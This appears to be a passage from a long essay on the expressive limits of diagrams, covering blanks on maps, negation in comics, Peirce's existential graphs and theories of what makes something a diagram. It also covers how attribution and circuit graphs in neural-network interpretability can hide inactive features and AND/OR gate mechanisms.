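| Draws a state that excludes it | The line's only train, drawn in section 7 | Section 4 is clear and the train is in section 7 |
| Leaves it out | A sketch of the line without any trains | Nothing about trains |
| Leaves it out, with a rule that every train appears | A panel with a red lamp for each section, lit when a train is there | Section 4 is clear, if the lamp works |
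| Adds a mark for "not" | A train in section 4 with a red bar through it | Section 4 is clear |

The sketch and the panel may look alike, since neither has a mark in section 4, but they have different rules for what a blank means. Under the panel's rule, the maker can record any number of empty sections without drawing anything, but every oversight becomes a false claim, because an occupied section with a broken bulb looks the same as a clear one. Adding a green lamp for "clear" solves this, because the signaller then knows that if both lamps are dark, the panel has no information about that section.

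Venn's shading is a mark for "not", and so is Peirce's cut, a closed line that denies whatever is drawn inside it. Unlike shading, a red bar has the drawback that the maker must draw the train to cross it out. People may find this awkward. In *“Looking at” Negation*, Orenes and colleagues found that people who heard "the figure is not blue" preferred looking at a phrase such as "no blue" to looking at a blue figure with a cross through it. However, where people look is only indirect evidence of what they understand.

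### Blank places on maps

Most philosophical argument about blanks concerns maps. If a map marks mountains with a symbol, readers naturally conclude that an area without the symbol has no mountains. Rescorla (2009), in *Predication and cartographic representation*, calls this the Absence Intuition. Rescorla uses it against Roberto Casati and Achille Varzi, who hold that maps work by predication, the way a sentence attaches a property to a thing. "Ben Nevis is a mountain" implies nothing about other places, so if a mountain symbol does have implications for the rest of the map, it must work differently.

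Elisabeth Camp agreed in 2007 that maps work differently from sentences, but argued that people could extend them to express "not", along with "or", "if" and "every". A struck-out mountain could then mean "no mountain here", and a blank would no longer have to mean anything. A third view is that blanks never represent absence. On this view, readers who assume that nothing is there are confusing what a map suggests with what it represents.

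Ordinary maps don't seem to follow one rule for blanks. If a current road atlas shows no motorway in a place, there almost certainly isn't one, but the absence of a footpath on the same page means very little. A tourist map with a few restaurant symbols doesn't imply that there is nowhere else to eat. The meaning of a blank depends on whether the mapmaker has undertaken to mark every instance, which they can do for one symbol and not for another. (Database designers use the term "closed-world assumption" for the assumption that everything unrecorded is false.) Nautical charts sometimes label an area "unsurveyed" so that sailors don't take a lack of marked rocks for safe water.

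The rule also determines what a correction means. In one of Heck's examples, someone's mental map has an object at a certain place, but when they get there they find a different object. They can move the first object's marker or remove it. If blanks mean nothing, removing it records that they don't know where the object is. If blanks mean absence, removing it records that the object is nowhere in the area, which they have no reason to believe.

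### When viewers notice what is missing

Sato and colleagues used Japanese comics to test whether pictures can convey "not". If they could not, people describing a wordless picture would have little reason to mention what isn't in it. The researchers collected 111 images that at least two of three judges thought expressed a negative. In 87 of them something was absent, as when a cup is empty. In the other 24 something lacked a property or failed to act, as when a body doesn't move.

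The researchers hid all the words and asked 459 people online to explain a panel in as much detail as possible. Some saw it among the surrounding panels and others saw it alone. 26 of the images also had a version without conventional symbols such as a broken outline. Other participants described panels from the same pages that the judges thought expressed no negative, which gave a baseline.

People used negative phrases significantly more often than at baseline for 49 of the 87 pictures of absence (56.3%) and 8 of the other 24 (33.3%). Of these 57 pictures, 34 needed the surrounding panels to prompt such phrases, because those panels could show something before it disappeared. Six more involved conventional symbols, in some cases as an alternative to the surrounding panels. Only 17 prompted negative phrases as single panels without such symbols, and 16 of those showed absence.

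The percentages don't measure how often pictures in general express negatives, because the researchers chose these pictures for that purpose. Their list of negative phrases also included some that a stricter list might leave out, such as "my wallet was stolen", "he ran away" and "my hands are numb".

In a second experiment, 205 people practised sorting pictures into those that did and didn't contain negation, then sorted new ones. They were right about 84% of the time for both kinds. One picture, captioned "There is no toilet paper", doesn't show any, so viewers have to know that toilets usually have some. All 21 people who saw it put it in the negative group. An image-recognition network got 61% right, where guessing would give 50%. Sato and colleagues suggest that it lacked this background knowledge, but it also had very few pictures to learn from.

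Sato, Mineshima and Ueda (2023), in *Can Negation Be Depicted?*, extended the work to photographs and again found that people recognise some images as expressing negation. *Can pictures say no or not?* reached a similar conclusion from a pilot study of advertisements. In a follow-up, *Can Machines and Humans Use Negation When Describing Images?*, Sato and Mineshima (2024) tested models trained on large collections of images and text. The models were still worse than people at writing captions with negation, but they improved when a question directed them to part of the image. Those models are now old, but the improvement makes sense if a question can supply an expectation that the picture doesn't.

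Other research links negation to expectations. Van Miltenburg, Morante and Elliott (2016), in *Pragmatic factors in image description*, sorted the negations people use when describing images and assessed how much background knowledge each kind requires. One of their examples is "A man without a shirt playing tennis". The man presumably has no trumpet either, but people wouldn't mention that because they don't expect a tennis player to have one. Barbara Kaup, a psychologist at the University of Tübingen, argues that negation typically rejects a salient expectation and directs attention to the relevant alternatives.

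These studies show that viewers can get a "no" from a wordless picture, but they don't refute Crane's claim about what a picture can do by itself. The baseline panels also left out countless things, so leaving something out isn't enough to express its absence. Viewers of the toilet picture also rely on what they know about toilets, and someone who had never heard of toilet paper would just see a toilet. A maker can therefore express "not" by leaving something out only if viewers expect to see it.

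### Four blanks in a circuit graph

The circuit graph for "DAG" shows little influence from "National", but this doesn't establish that the model ignores the word, as readers who expected it to matter might conclude. The word may act through the attention patterns, which the method doesn't trace.

Suppose an attribution graph omits any arrow whose value (activity times weight) is smaller than 0.05, and four features might affect the same target.

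| Source | Activity | Weight | Value | Why there is no arrow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 2 | 0 | 0 | No direct effect |
| Q | 2 | 0.02 | 0.04 | Too small, so pruned |
| R | 0 | −3 | 0 | Inactive on this prompt |
| S | 2 | not computed | not computed | Acts only by changing attention patterns |

The drawing has the same blank in all four cases. P's blank comes closest to meaning "no", although P may still affect the target through other features. Q has a small effect, and whether the drawing shows it depends on a cut-off that someone chose. That choice also makes the remaining arrows less certain. R would have a large effect if it were active, and S may already be having one.

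A graph leaves out all inactive features. These are by far the most common kind of missing feature, because only a tiny fraction of a transcoder's features are active on any token.

A negative arrow shows inhibition, though it might look like a way to draw "not". A feature with an activity of 2 and a weight of −0.5 lowers the target's input by 1 on this prompt, so it does influence the target. Nor does the arrow mean that the property the target stands for is absent, because the target may still be active if other features raise its input by more. Biologists often draw inhibition as a line with a flat bar at the end, which a reader used to prohibition signs could take to mean that there is no connection.

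### An answer that depends on a feature staying off

Suppose a model answers questions about famous people but declines to answer when the name is invented. Four features are involved. "Question" has an activity of 1 on both prompts, and "known name" has an activity of 2 for a famous person and 0 for an invented one. The inputs to the other two are

decline = question − known name

answer = (2 × question) − (3 × decline).

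A feature's activity equals its input if that is above zero, and is otherwise zero.

| | Famous name | Invented name |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known name, activity | 2 | 0 |
| Decline, input | 1 − 2 = −1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Decline, activity | 0 | 1 |
| Answer, input | 2 − 0 = 2 | 2 − 3 = −1 |
| Answer, activity | 2 | 0 |

The attribution graph for the famous name has a single arrow into "answer", from "question", with a value of 2, which is the whole input to "answer". But "question" contributes the same amount when the name is invented, so it can't explain why the model answered one question and not the other. The model answered the question about the famous name because "known name" kept "decline" off. "Decline" is missing from the graph because it is inactive. "Known name" is active, but its only arrow goes to "decline". Without "decline", it has no path to the answer, so pruning removes it.

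Setting "known name" to zero would turn "decline" on and "answer" off, so "answer" depends on "known name" even though no path connects them. This is the opposite of the three-unit network in the discussion of free rides, where a path led from A to C but C did not depend on A.

*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) describes a method that can recover the missing part. The method makes attribution graphs for FLUX.1, a text-to-image model. Each graph explains one chosen feature by tracing its input rather than its activity. An inactive feature has zero activity, so there is nothing to divide among its sources. Its input is still the sum of their contributions plus a constant, even when the total is negative.

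For the famous name, the input to "decline" is −1, the sum of +1 from "question" and −2 from "known name", so "known name" suppressed "decline". Because the weight from "decline" to "answer" is −3, this suppression explains why the model answered.

The method is limited because someone first has to choose "decline" as the feature to trace. Mazur and colleagues allow up to 1,000 computation passes for a graph, which takes about 40 minutes on one powerful chip, so nobody could trace millions of inactive features this way. Mazur and colleagues instead find candidates by browsing the features or comparing prompts. In the example, comparing the two prompts would show that "decline" is active only for the invented name.

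The sources in their graphs also have to be active. Suppose "decline" had only one input, from an "unfamiliar name" feature. For a famous name that feature would be off, and a researcher tracing "decline" would find no arrows. The method can identify what suppressed a feature, but not what would have turned it on. To find that out, a researcher has to look at a prompt where the feature is active.

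Testing the explanation also takes care, because some interventions have no effect on a feature whose activity is zero. Mazur and colleagues multiply a feature's activity by a chosen number, which leaves a zero unchanged, as does zero ablation. Mean ablation might turn "decline" on, but only if its average activity is high enough. Setting "decline" to 1 directly, which should stop the answer, would be more reliable, as would setting "known name" to zero and checking that "decline" comes on.

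### Marks for what is missing

A graph could distinguish the four blanks with a few extra marks:

- **No effect:** a thin line labelled "0", for a connection that the researcher checked.
- **Pruned:** one grey arrow into each node, labelled with the sum of the contributions left out.
- **Inactive:** a hollow node for the feature, with a dashed arrow labelled with its weight, such as "−3 if active".
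- **Not traced:** a hatched band labelled "attention not traced", like an unsurveyed area on a chart.

The grey arrow matters because contributions too small to draw individually can have a large total. A hundred contributions of 0.04, for example, add 4 to the target's input, twice the value of the only arrow in the famous-name graph. Mazur and colleagues similarly fold the arrows from features they haven't traced into error nodes, which almost preserves the total. One of their illustrations also uses outlined circles for features whose incoming arrows they haven't yet computed and filled circles for the rest, so that readers don't mistake a lack of incoming arrows for a lack of causes.

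Contributions of opposite sign can cancel in a sum. Mazur and colleagues combine a feature's contributions across positions in the image, and they warn that this can hide cancellations. A feature that adds 1 at one position and subtracts 1 at another would total 0, even though it has an effect at both. A line labelled "0" should therefore indicate whether the zero is a total.

Nobody could mark every blank, since even a graph with 55 nodes has 1,485 pairs of nodes, and the inactive features number in the millions. It makes more sense to mark the blanks where a reader would expect an arrow, and to state in the caption that the others should not be read as "no". A second prompt can help identify which inactive features to show. If "decline" is active for an invented name and inactive for a famous one, it is worth showing as a hollow node in the famous-name graph, while a feature that is inactive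 for both can usually be left out.

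## Whether the limits belong to diagrams or to particular notations

Designers have found remedies for most of the difficulties diagrams have with "or", "not" and "every", though these remedies usually have drawbacks. Perhaps diagrams as such cannot express these words, and each remedy adds a piece of language to the page. Or the difficulties may come only from the notations people tried first, such as circles and tables.

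The strong thesis is that no diagram can express the full range of statements that combine "or", "not", "every" and "some", whatever marks its designer chooses. Stenning and Lemon come close to this when they treat diagrams in general as limited in expressive power. Peirce devised a possible counterexample in the 1890s.

### Existential graphs

Peirce drew graphs of relations as early as 1882, but they could not express every combination of "not", "every" and "some". The existential graphs he developed from about 1896 can express all of these combinations. *Existential Graphs* combines a tutorial that Peirce wrote in 1909 with a modern commentary by John Sowa, who based his own computer notation on Peirce's graphs.

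The system has three devices. Peirce called the page the sheet of assertion, and writing a statement on it asserts that statement. Writing two statements anywhere on the sheet asserts both. Drawing a closed curve, called a cut, denies whatever is inside it. A heavy line means "something", so a line attached to the word "man" means that there is a man.

In a line of type, brackets can stand for the curves.

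| Statement | What to draw | In brackets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P and Q | P and Q anywhere on the sheet | P Q |
| Not P | A curve around P | (P) |
| If P then Q | A curve around Q, and a larger one around that curve and P | (P (Q)) |
| P or Q | A curve around each, and a larger one around both curves | ((P) (Q)) |

"If P then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false, so the maker draws "P and not Q" and denies it with a curve. "P or Q" is false only when both are false, so the maker draws "not P and not Q" and denies that in the same way.

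Extra crosses on a floor plan can only add claims, but extra marks inside one of Peirce's curves, or cuts, weaken the claim. Peirce wrote in a lecture manuscript, *MS 455-456 (1903)*, "The more you scribe on the bottom of a cut, the less you assert." For example, the graph (P) rules out every situation in which P is true, but once Q is added, the graph (P Q) rules out only those in which P and Q are both true.

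"Every man loves some woman" also needs lines. It means that there is no man without a woman he loves, which the maker can draw in three steps:

1. Draw a large curve, and inside it a line attached to "man".
2. Draw a smaller curve inside the large one, and continue the man's line into it, as far as the left side of "loves".
3. Inside the smaller curve, draw a second line from the right side of "loves" to "woman".

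In symbols, this is

¬∃x (x is a man ∧ ¬∃y (y is a woman ∧ x loves y)),

where ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". The woman's line lies entirely within the smaller curve, so there can be a different woman for each man. To show that a single woman is loved by every man, the maker moves "woman" to the open sheet and runs its line inwards to "loves". The reader works from the outside in, and each line counts from the outermost point it reaches. Peirce's earlier algebra made the same distinction by the order of two symbols, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce’s Deductive Logic* explains. Constraint diagrams needed a reading tree for it.

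Small differences in a line's position can therefore greatly change a graph's meaning. If a line attached to "phoenix" stays inside a curve, the graph means that there are no phoenixes, but if the line's free end extends outside it, the graph means only that something is not a phoenix.

These devices give the graphs roughly the power of first-order logic, the standard modern logic of "and", "or", "not", "if", "every" and "some", including relations and identity. Any statement in that logic can be rewritten with just "and", "not", "something" and identity, since "every" means "not something not", and Peirce has a device for each. He also drew a small bridge where one line crosses another, so his graphs can represent the networks that connected blobs cannot.

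The match is not quite exact. *Equilibrium Graphs* (2016) notes that the system has no specific way to represent constants, such as the name "Socrates", and *The Flower Calculus* (2024) describes it as first-order logic without function symbols, such as "the father of". Bellucci and Pietarinen (2016), in *Existential Graphs as an Instrument of Logical Analysis*, say only that it corresponds to a fragment of the logic. But the gaps are easy to fill. Someone drawing a graph can treat "is Socrates" as an ordinary description and add a graph stating that exactly one thing fits it, and can treat "is the father of" as a relation in much the same way. So if existential graphs are diagrams, the strong thesis is false.

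### Is the curve a symbol in disguise?

Someone who holds the strong thesis can answer that existential graphs are only partly diagrams. A curve around P is a conventional symbol for negation and, unlike Euler's nested circles, doesn't look like what it means. Crane and Sainsbury could say the same of a squiggle that means "this is not so". They can add that every such symbol removes some of the free rides that made the drawing useful.

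Peirce's own practice supports the claim that the curve is a symbol. He later used colours and specially marked boundaries for possibility, so enclosing something means "not" only when a rule gives it that meaning. Placing statements side by side to mean "and" was also a choice, since it meant "or" in the entitative graphs he had invented just before.

But the curve also shows how much is being negated. If someone wrote "not" beside P and Q, a reader couldn't tell whether it applied to P alone or to both, whereas the curve encloses everything it negates. Bellucci and Pietarinen emphasise that Peirce's notation uses one sign for both the negation and its scope. The curve marks scope by using space much as Euler's circles do, because whatever is inside an inner curve is also inside the outer one.

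The claim about free rides fails for a plain label. The word "abstainers" on a circle doesn't resemble abstainers, but the reader still gets free rides when that circle is inside another. The free rides even depend on the labels, because nested circles without them don't represent anything in particular. So a mark can be entirely symbolic without reducing what the reader can conclude from the diagram.

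The curve makes it harder to read conclusions directly from a graph. A reader of "P Q" can see that P is true, but neither P nor "not P" follows from (P Q). Lines show this more clearly. If one line joins "male", "human" and "African", the same individual is all three. A formula might state x = y and y = z and need a further step to reach x = z, but the line already shows that conclusion. If the line passes through an otherwise empty curve, however, the things at its two ends are different. A reader who followed the line without noticing the curve would conclude that they were the same.

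The cost also appears in the simplest chain of reasoning. Nested Euler circles for "All C are A" and "All A are B" already contain "All C are B". In existential graphs, the corresponding premises "if C then A" and "if A then B" are two separate drawings, (C (A)) and (A (B)), and the conclusion isn't on the page. The reader has to produce it with rules that Peirce, according to *Peirce's Rules of Inference*, discovered in 1897. In *MS 455-456 (1903)* he groups them into three pairs:

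- **Erasure and insertion:** anything inside an even number of curves, including none, can be erased, and anything can be inserted inside an odd number.
- **Iteration and deiteration:** a graph can be copied into its own area or one further in, and such a copy can be erased.
- **Double cut:** two curves with nothing between them can be added or removed.

The conclusion takes four steps:

1. Copy the second premise beside the A in the first: (C (A (A (B)))).
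2. Erase the inner A, which repeats the A outside it: (C (A ((B)))).
3. Remove the double curve around B: (C (A B)).
4. Erase the remaining A, which is inside two curves: (C (B)).

The result means "if C then B". The version with classes needs further steps to join the lines.

The curve also lets one drawing express several equivalent sentences. *Equilibrium Graphs* gives an example that would be written (rains (umbrella) (wet)) in brackets. It can be read as "if it rains and there is no umbrella, someone gets wet", as "if it rains and nobody gets wet, there is an umbrella", or as "there is no rain, or there is an umbrella, or someone gets wet". Getting from one of these sentences to another takes a step, but the drawing stays the same. Shin built a method of reading the graphs on this fact, though Bellucci and Pietarinen (2020), in *Notational Differences*, reject the idea of multiple readings.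 The gain is modest because the readings only reword one another.

The objection is therefore right that adding the curve loses free rides, but wrong about the reason. Unlike a label, which leaves the meaning of the other marks unchanged, a curve changes what every mark inside it contributes, so a reader can no longer interpret those marks without considering the curve.

### Where diagrams end and sentences begin

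Whether existential graphs refute the strong thesis depends on whether they count as diagrams, and philosophers have proposed several tests for this. Stenning (2000) compares some of them in *Distinctions with Differences*. His own test is whether readers interpret a representation directly. On a floor plan, each direction on the page always means the same direction in the building. Sentences are indirect, because readers must work out the grammar before they know what a relation between words means. In "Ada, who admires Ben, drives", the driver is Ada, even though "Ben" is next to "drives".

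By this test, existential graphs without curves are close to diagrams. When there are curves, the reader has to work out how they are nested before deciding what P contributes, so the nesting is a kind of grammar. The test also helps explain the loss of free rides. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stenning thinks directness makes possible an "agglomerative" style of reasoning, in which facts build up in a single representation.

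Greenberg (2022), in *The Iconic-Symbolic Spectrum*, looks instead at the rules that connect signs with their meanings. Suppose a dial with five settings, from 0° to 180°, shows how many gallons are in a tank. Under one rule, the number of gallons is the angle divided by 45. Under another, someone has matched angles and volumes at random, so that, for example, 90° means 0 gallons and 180° means 1.

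The division rule is iconic in Greenberg's sense because it computes the meaning of every setting in the same way, from the sign itself. The random list is symbolic because each setting has its own entry and the volume isn't calculated from the angle. Someone who understands two settings of the iconic dial can work out the rest, but a user of the symbolic one has to learn all five.

Suppose the tank's owner adds a sixth setting, at 225°, to mean "one gallon or three". On the symbolic dial, this is just another entry. The iconic rule already makes 225° mean five gallons, so the owner needs an exception, and a reader can no longer work out every setting from the rule. Greenberg notes more generally that symbolic rules are flexible but have to be learned item by item, while iconic rules are economical but limited in what they can express.

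A notation can also be symbolic in its parts and iconic in their arrangement. Greenberg classifies Euler diagrams this way, because a list fixes which circle stands for which class, while one rule covers every arrangement of circles. Existential graphs would fall further towards the symbolic end, because they need separate rules for statements placed side by side, for curves and for lines, much as a logical language does. The line is their most iconic part, because its continuity matches the way identity carries over from one thing to the next.

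According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, others doubt that anyone can give necessary and sufficient conditions for being a diagram. Giardino (2013), in *Towards a diagrammatic classification*, sorts diagrams by whether people use them as static or dynamic, and by how closely the space of the drawing corresponds to what it represents.

This doubt weakens the strong thesis more than the counterexample does. Existential graphs refute the thesis if "diagram" covers any meaningful arrangement of marks in two dimensions. Excluding any notation with a conventional mark for "not" protects the thesis only by defining the counterexamples away. Stenning's and Greenberg's tests offer a better question, which is how much a notation loses as it becomes more like a language.

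### The trade-off that remains

The weaker thesis is that a notation that can leave more unspecified makes some conclusions harder to reach. Either the conclusions no longer appear in the drawing, or the drawing becomes larger or harder to read. The thesis is about the effects of changing a notation, so it doesn't depend on a definition of "diagram".

*On The Reasonable Effectiveness of Relational Diagrams* (2024), a paper on database queries, objects that Peirce's line shows both that something exists and that two things are identical, which can make a graph ambiguous. *Relational Diagrams* (2022) says that such graphs have led to repeated misinterpretations and continuing disputes about how to read them. It proposes a notation with boxes for "not" and lines that are clearer because they only connect attributes, but limits it to non-disjunctive queries.

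A notation that gained expressive power without losing any observable conclusion would refute the weaker thesis. But a designer could meet this condition trivially by adding Peirce's curve to Euler's circles and never using it in the old drawings, which would keep all their free rides. A real counterexample would also need new drawings that offer as many free rides as the old ones and are about as small and easy to make.

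No notation for first-order logic can make every conclusion visible. In 1936, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no mechanical procedure can determine in every case whether a conclusion follows from given premises. If a notation made every conclusion visible, people could settle the question by drawing the premises and inspecting the drawing, as long as they did both by fixed rules. The result applies to sentences as well as diagrams.

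Some notations can leave open details that others have to show. Greenberg compares a timeline with a graph in which arrows mean "before". Someone who knows only that A came before B and before C can't put them on a timeline without also showing how B and C are related in time. Arrows from A to B and from A to C leave that open. If a chain of arrows also counts as "before", the graph still shows everything that follows from what the person knows about which event came first. But it can take more effort to read, because comparing the first and last of twenty events in a row may mean tracing 19 arrows instead of looking at two positions on a timeline.

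Venn's shading also nearly succeeds. It is more expressive than Euler's circles, and a reader can still observe every "all" or "no" statement that follows from the diagram, so by the logician's test nothing is lost. But participants in Blake and colleagues' experiments did far worse with Venn diagrams than with Euler diagrams.

So the weaker thesis is a mathematical result for the most powerful notations and an empirical generalisation for the rest. It doesn't imply that every improvement has a drawback. Shin made Peirce's version of Venn diagrams clearer without reducing its power, which shows that a notation can be worse than it needs to be. To refute the generalisation, someone would have to show that readers draw the same conclusions from a richer notation as quickly and accurately as from the original.

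### Sentences beside drawings

Designers can also leave the drawing simple and put the abstract information in sentences beside it. Hyperproof does this for arrangements of blocks, and Mumma's Eu does it for geometry. Such mixed representations need rules for moving information between the drawing and the sentences.

Suppose a feature table has a French column with a dash for each of Ada, Ben and Cleo, meaning that nothing is known about whether they speak it. The three dashes allow eight situations. Adding the sentence "Exactly two of them speak French" beside the table reduces these to three.

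| Ada's cell | Situations the table allows | Situations the table and sentence allow together | What can be added to the table |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dash | 8 | 3 | Nothing |
| Blank | 4 | 1 | Circles for Ben and Cleo |
| Circle | 4 | 2 | Nothing, unless the reader draws two cases |

A claim can safely move between the table and the sentence if it is true in every situation that the two together allow, because writing it down then rules out none of those situations. If Ada's cell is blank, the reader can fill in the other two cells this way. If her cell has a circle, either Ben or Cleo speaks French but not both, so a circle for Ben would be a guess.

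The reader can still draw one table in which Ben speaks French and another in which Cleo does. The rules must then ensure that the tables cover every remaining possibility, and let the reader conclude only what holds in all of them. Here the reader can conclude that exactly one of Ben and Cleo speaks French, but not that Ben does.

Taking information from a drawing needs the most care, because drawings are often over-specific. Eu's rules for reading a figure must allow only those relations that hold in every configuration the proof covers. Miller's contradiction arose because the original rules allowed others. The labels in the text and the figure must also match, so that "angle ACF" in a sentence refers to the angle marked in the figure.

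The same test applies to a circuit graph and its caption. Arrows from A to B and from B to C don't show whether C depends on A, so a claim in the caption that C depends on A has to come from an experiment that removes A.

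## Joint causes: what two arrows into one node leave unsaid

Removing A can show that C depends on it, but not how A and B work together. C may need both, or either one may be enough. If C stays the same without A, A may have nothing to do with C, or B alone may have kept C going. A graph with two plain arrows into C doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

### Two meanings of "A or B caused C"

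Suppose a researcher has seen only two runs of the toy network. C was on when A and B were both on, and off when both were off. If the researcher says "A or B caused C", this could mean "one of them did, but I don't know which" or "either of them would have been enough". The first expresses the researcher's uncertainty, but the second describes the network and could be true even if the researcher knew everything about it.

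If every part is either on or off, exactly four mechanisms fit those two runs. They differ in what happens when only one of A and B is on.

| Mechanism | C when only A is on | C when only B is on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C copies A | on | off |
| C copies B | off | on |
| Either is enough (OR) | on | on |
| Both are needed (AND) | off | off |

If we know only that C copies either A or B, two mechanisms are possible, and a run with only A on would show which is right. An OR gate is a single mechanism, so further runs could only confirm it.

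In Shin's Venn-II, a line between two whole diagrams means that at least one of them is right. The same line could show uncertainty about whether A or B causes C, by joining a graph that has only the arrow from A to one that has only the arrow from B. But if C computes the OR of A and B, both graphs are wrong, because each leaves out an arrow.

### One pair of arrows, three mechanisms

C may also be a sum, which counts how many of A and B are on. With 1 for on and 0 for off, the three mechanisms give these values for C:

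| Run | AND | OR | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both on | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Both on, then A ablated | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both off, then A restored | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Ablating A starts with both inputs on, and restoring A starts with both off. Each test ends with one input on, so C ends at the same value in both. If C is an AND, only ablation changes it, from 1 to 0. If C is an OR, only restoration changes it, from 0 to 1. If C is a sum, both tests change it.

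The weights in an attribution graph don't settle the matter either. Suppose A and B each contribute 1 to C's input, so that both arrows have the value 1 and the total input x is 2. If ReLU means "replace a negative number with zero", C could respond in any of these ways:

- AND: ReLU(x − 1)
- OR: 1 − ReLU(1 − x)
- Sum: ReLU(x)

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025), Chen, Zhu and colleagues use these three rules in a toy transformer. The two arrows have the same values under each rule.

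### Why each kind of search misses some causes

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that ablation tests whether a component is necessary to maintain a behaviour, while denoising tests whether the component is sufficient to restore it. Neither input to an OR gate is necessary, and neither input to an AND gate is sufficient.

They illustrate this with an invented model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron turns the combination into "Prize". Ablation detects the head, the neuron and both words. Denoising detects only the neuron, because restoring one word leaves the other corrupted. Mueller describes the opposite problem, in which tests that remove one cause at a time systematically miss causes when several are each sufficient.

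Chen and colleagues define three kinds of gate by how a receiving node's effect on the output changes when its senders are ablated:

- **AND:** the effect nearly disappears if any sender is ablated.
- **OR:** the effect remains until every sender is ablated.
- **ADDER:** the effect is greatest with all the senders, falls substantially with each one ablated, and reaches zero when none is left.

Which arrows end up in the graph also depends on the search method. Linear estimation scores each arrow while the others stay in place. With ablation, both arrows into an OR gate score close to zero, so the graph includes neither. A greedy search tests arrows one at a time and permanently removes any whose removal makes little difference. If it tests A's arrow first, C stays on, so that arrow is removed. Removing B's arrow would then turn C off, so B's arrow stays. Starting with B would keep A's arrow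 instead. A third method learns which arrows to keep by optimisation, and it also tends to keep one arrow into an OR gate, depending on its starting values. With denoising, all three methods have the same problem with AND gates.

The finished graph may therefore have one arrow into C where the network has two. It shows one particular cause when either would be enough, just as a table of printers can't show that two models have a function without specifying which two. The reader can't tell that the choice of cause was arbitrary.

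Chen and colleagues measured some of this arbitrariness by running searches with 30 random seeds and counting the arrows on which pairs of graphs differed. Combining ablation with denoising reduced the difference in every setting. The reduction averaged about 510 arrows for the optimisation method on one task, with graphs of 5,000 arrows.

The two usual tests of a circuit also favour different graphs. A circuit is faithful if it can do the task on its own, and complete if the network can't do the task without it.

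| Gate | Smallest faithful circuit keeps | Smallest complete circuit keeps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AND | Every arrow | Any one arrow |
| OR | Any one arrow | Every arrow |
| ADDER | Every arrow | Every arrow |

An OR gate works as long as one of its incoming arrows remains, so stopping it requires removing them all. Removing any one arrow stops an AND gate, which needs all of them to work. The proof considers one gate at a time and assumes that the receiving node acts directly on the output. In a deeper network, removing only the last arrows before the output would also stop the task, so a circuit made up of just those arrows could pass the completeness test while omitting most of the mechanism.

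### Sorting the arrows into gates

Because the two searches miss different arrows, comparing their results can reveal the gates. Chen and colleagues label an arrow AND if only the ablation search finds it, OR if only the denoising search does, and ADDER if both do. This takes at most about twice as long as a single search, whereas testing every combination of n components would take 2^n runs.

They tested the method on GPT-2 small, an early open model from OpenAI, using three tasks:

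| Task | Prompt | Expected answer | Change in the corrupted prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indirect object | When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary | The second "John" becomes "Alice" |
| Greater than | The war lasted from 1517 to 15 | 18 or higher | 1517 becomes 1501 |
| Agreement | Many girls insulted | themselves | "girls" becomes "girl" |

On the indirect-object task, they removed one or two arrows into the same node and measured the node's remaining effect on the output. The figures are KL divergences, which measure how far apart two sets of probabilities are.

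| Arrows left in place | AND | OR | ADDER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.65 |
| Only one | 0.02 or 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.32 or 0.36 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(The table's caption in the paper describes these as changes caused by ablation, but only the reading in the text, as remaining effects, fits the numbers.)

The pattern is close to the ideal one, but much of it follows from how the arrows were sorted. An arrow counts as OR only if the ablation search missed it, so removing it alone was unlikely to matter much. The figures show that the sorting worked as intended, but not that these three categories are the right ones.

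The functions of the attention heads give more independent support. Earlier researchers had worked out what many heads do in the indirect-object task, and Chen and colleagues didn't use that information in the sorting. They found that AND gates mostly combine different functions. For example, induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, need input both from heads that detect a repeated word and from heads that attend to the previous word. OR gates almost always receive several arrows from heads with the same function, as expected if those heads are backups.

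Combining the searches also made the circuits more complete. When a circuit of 5,000 arrows found by linear estimation was ablated, the model got 29% of the indirect-object answers right if the circuit came from ablation alone and 9% if it came from the combined search. For the greedy search, the figures were 26% and 21%. Averaged across methods, the combined circuits were about as faithful as those from ablation alone.

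The proportions of the gates are less informative about GPT-2, because they varied with the search method. The greedy search found nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER arrows. Linear estimation found far fewer OR arrows, and the optimisation method found few OR or AND arrows. Chen and colleagues explain that methods that rank arrows by their individual effects tend to drop arrows that share a gate's effect with others.

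The labels also depend on how many arrows each search keeps. If the denoising search keeps too few, it misses some ADDER arrows, which then look like AND arrows because only the ablation search found them. Chen and colleagues reduce this problem by keeping about the same number of arrows in both searches.

### Mechanisms that don't fit the three gates

An exclusive-or turns C on when exactly one of A and B is on. A veto lets A turn C on unless B is also on, much as "known name" kept "decline" off in the famous-name example.

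| Run | Exclusive-or | Veto by B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both on | 0 | 0 |
| Only A on | 1 | 1 |
| Only B on | 1 | 0 |
| Both off | 0 | 0 |

With the exclusive-or, ablating or restoring either input changes C. Both searches measure the size of a change but not its direction, so they find both arrows, and the comparison labels them ADDER. A reader would then expect C to be strongest when A and B are both on, but C is off in that case.

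With the veto, the two arrows into C get different labels, and both are wrong. When A and B both start on, ablating A changes nothing, but when both start off, restoring A turns C on, so A's arrow gets the label OR. From the same starting points, ablating B turns C on and restoring B changes nothing, so B's arrow gets the label AND.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison can't capture an exclusive-or, but argue that the three gates cover every arrow in their circuits. Every arrow found by either search does get a label, but the label may be wrong. Both searches may also miss some arrows. Suppose C needs at least two of three inputs. Ablating one leaves two, which is enough, and restoring one to a run with none is not enough, so a method that scores arrows one at a time would find none of the three.

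The experiments often contain the missing information, but the sorting discards it. With two inputs, the starting runs and the single changes cover all four combinations in the table. Anyone who recorded C's value in each run could identify the exclusive-or and the veto, as long as C responds to its inputs in the same way in normal and corrupted runs. For n inputs, where n is at least three, these runs cover 2n + 2 of the 2^n combinations, which is all eight for three inputs, 10 of 16 for four and 22 of 1,024 for ten.

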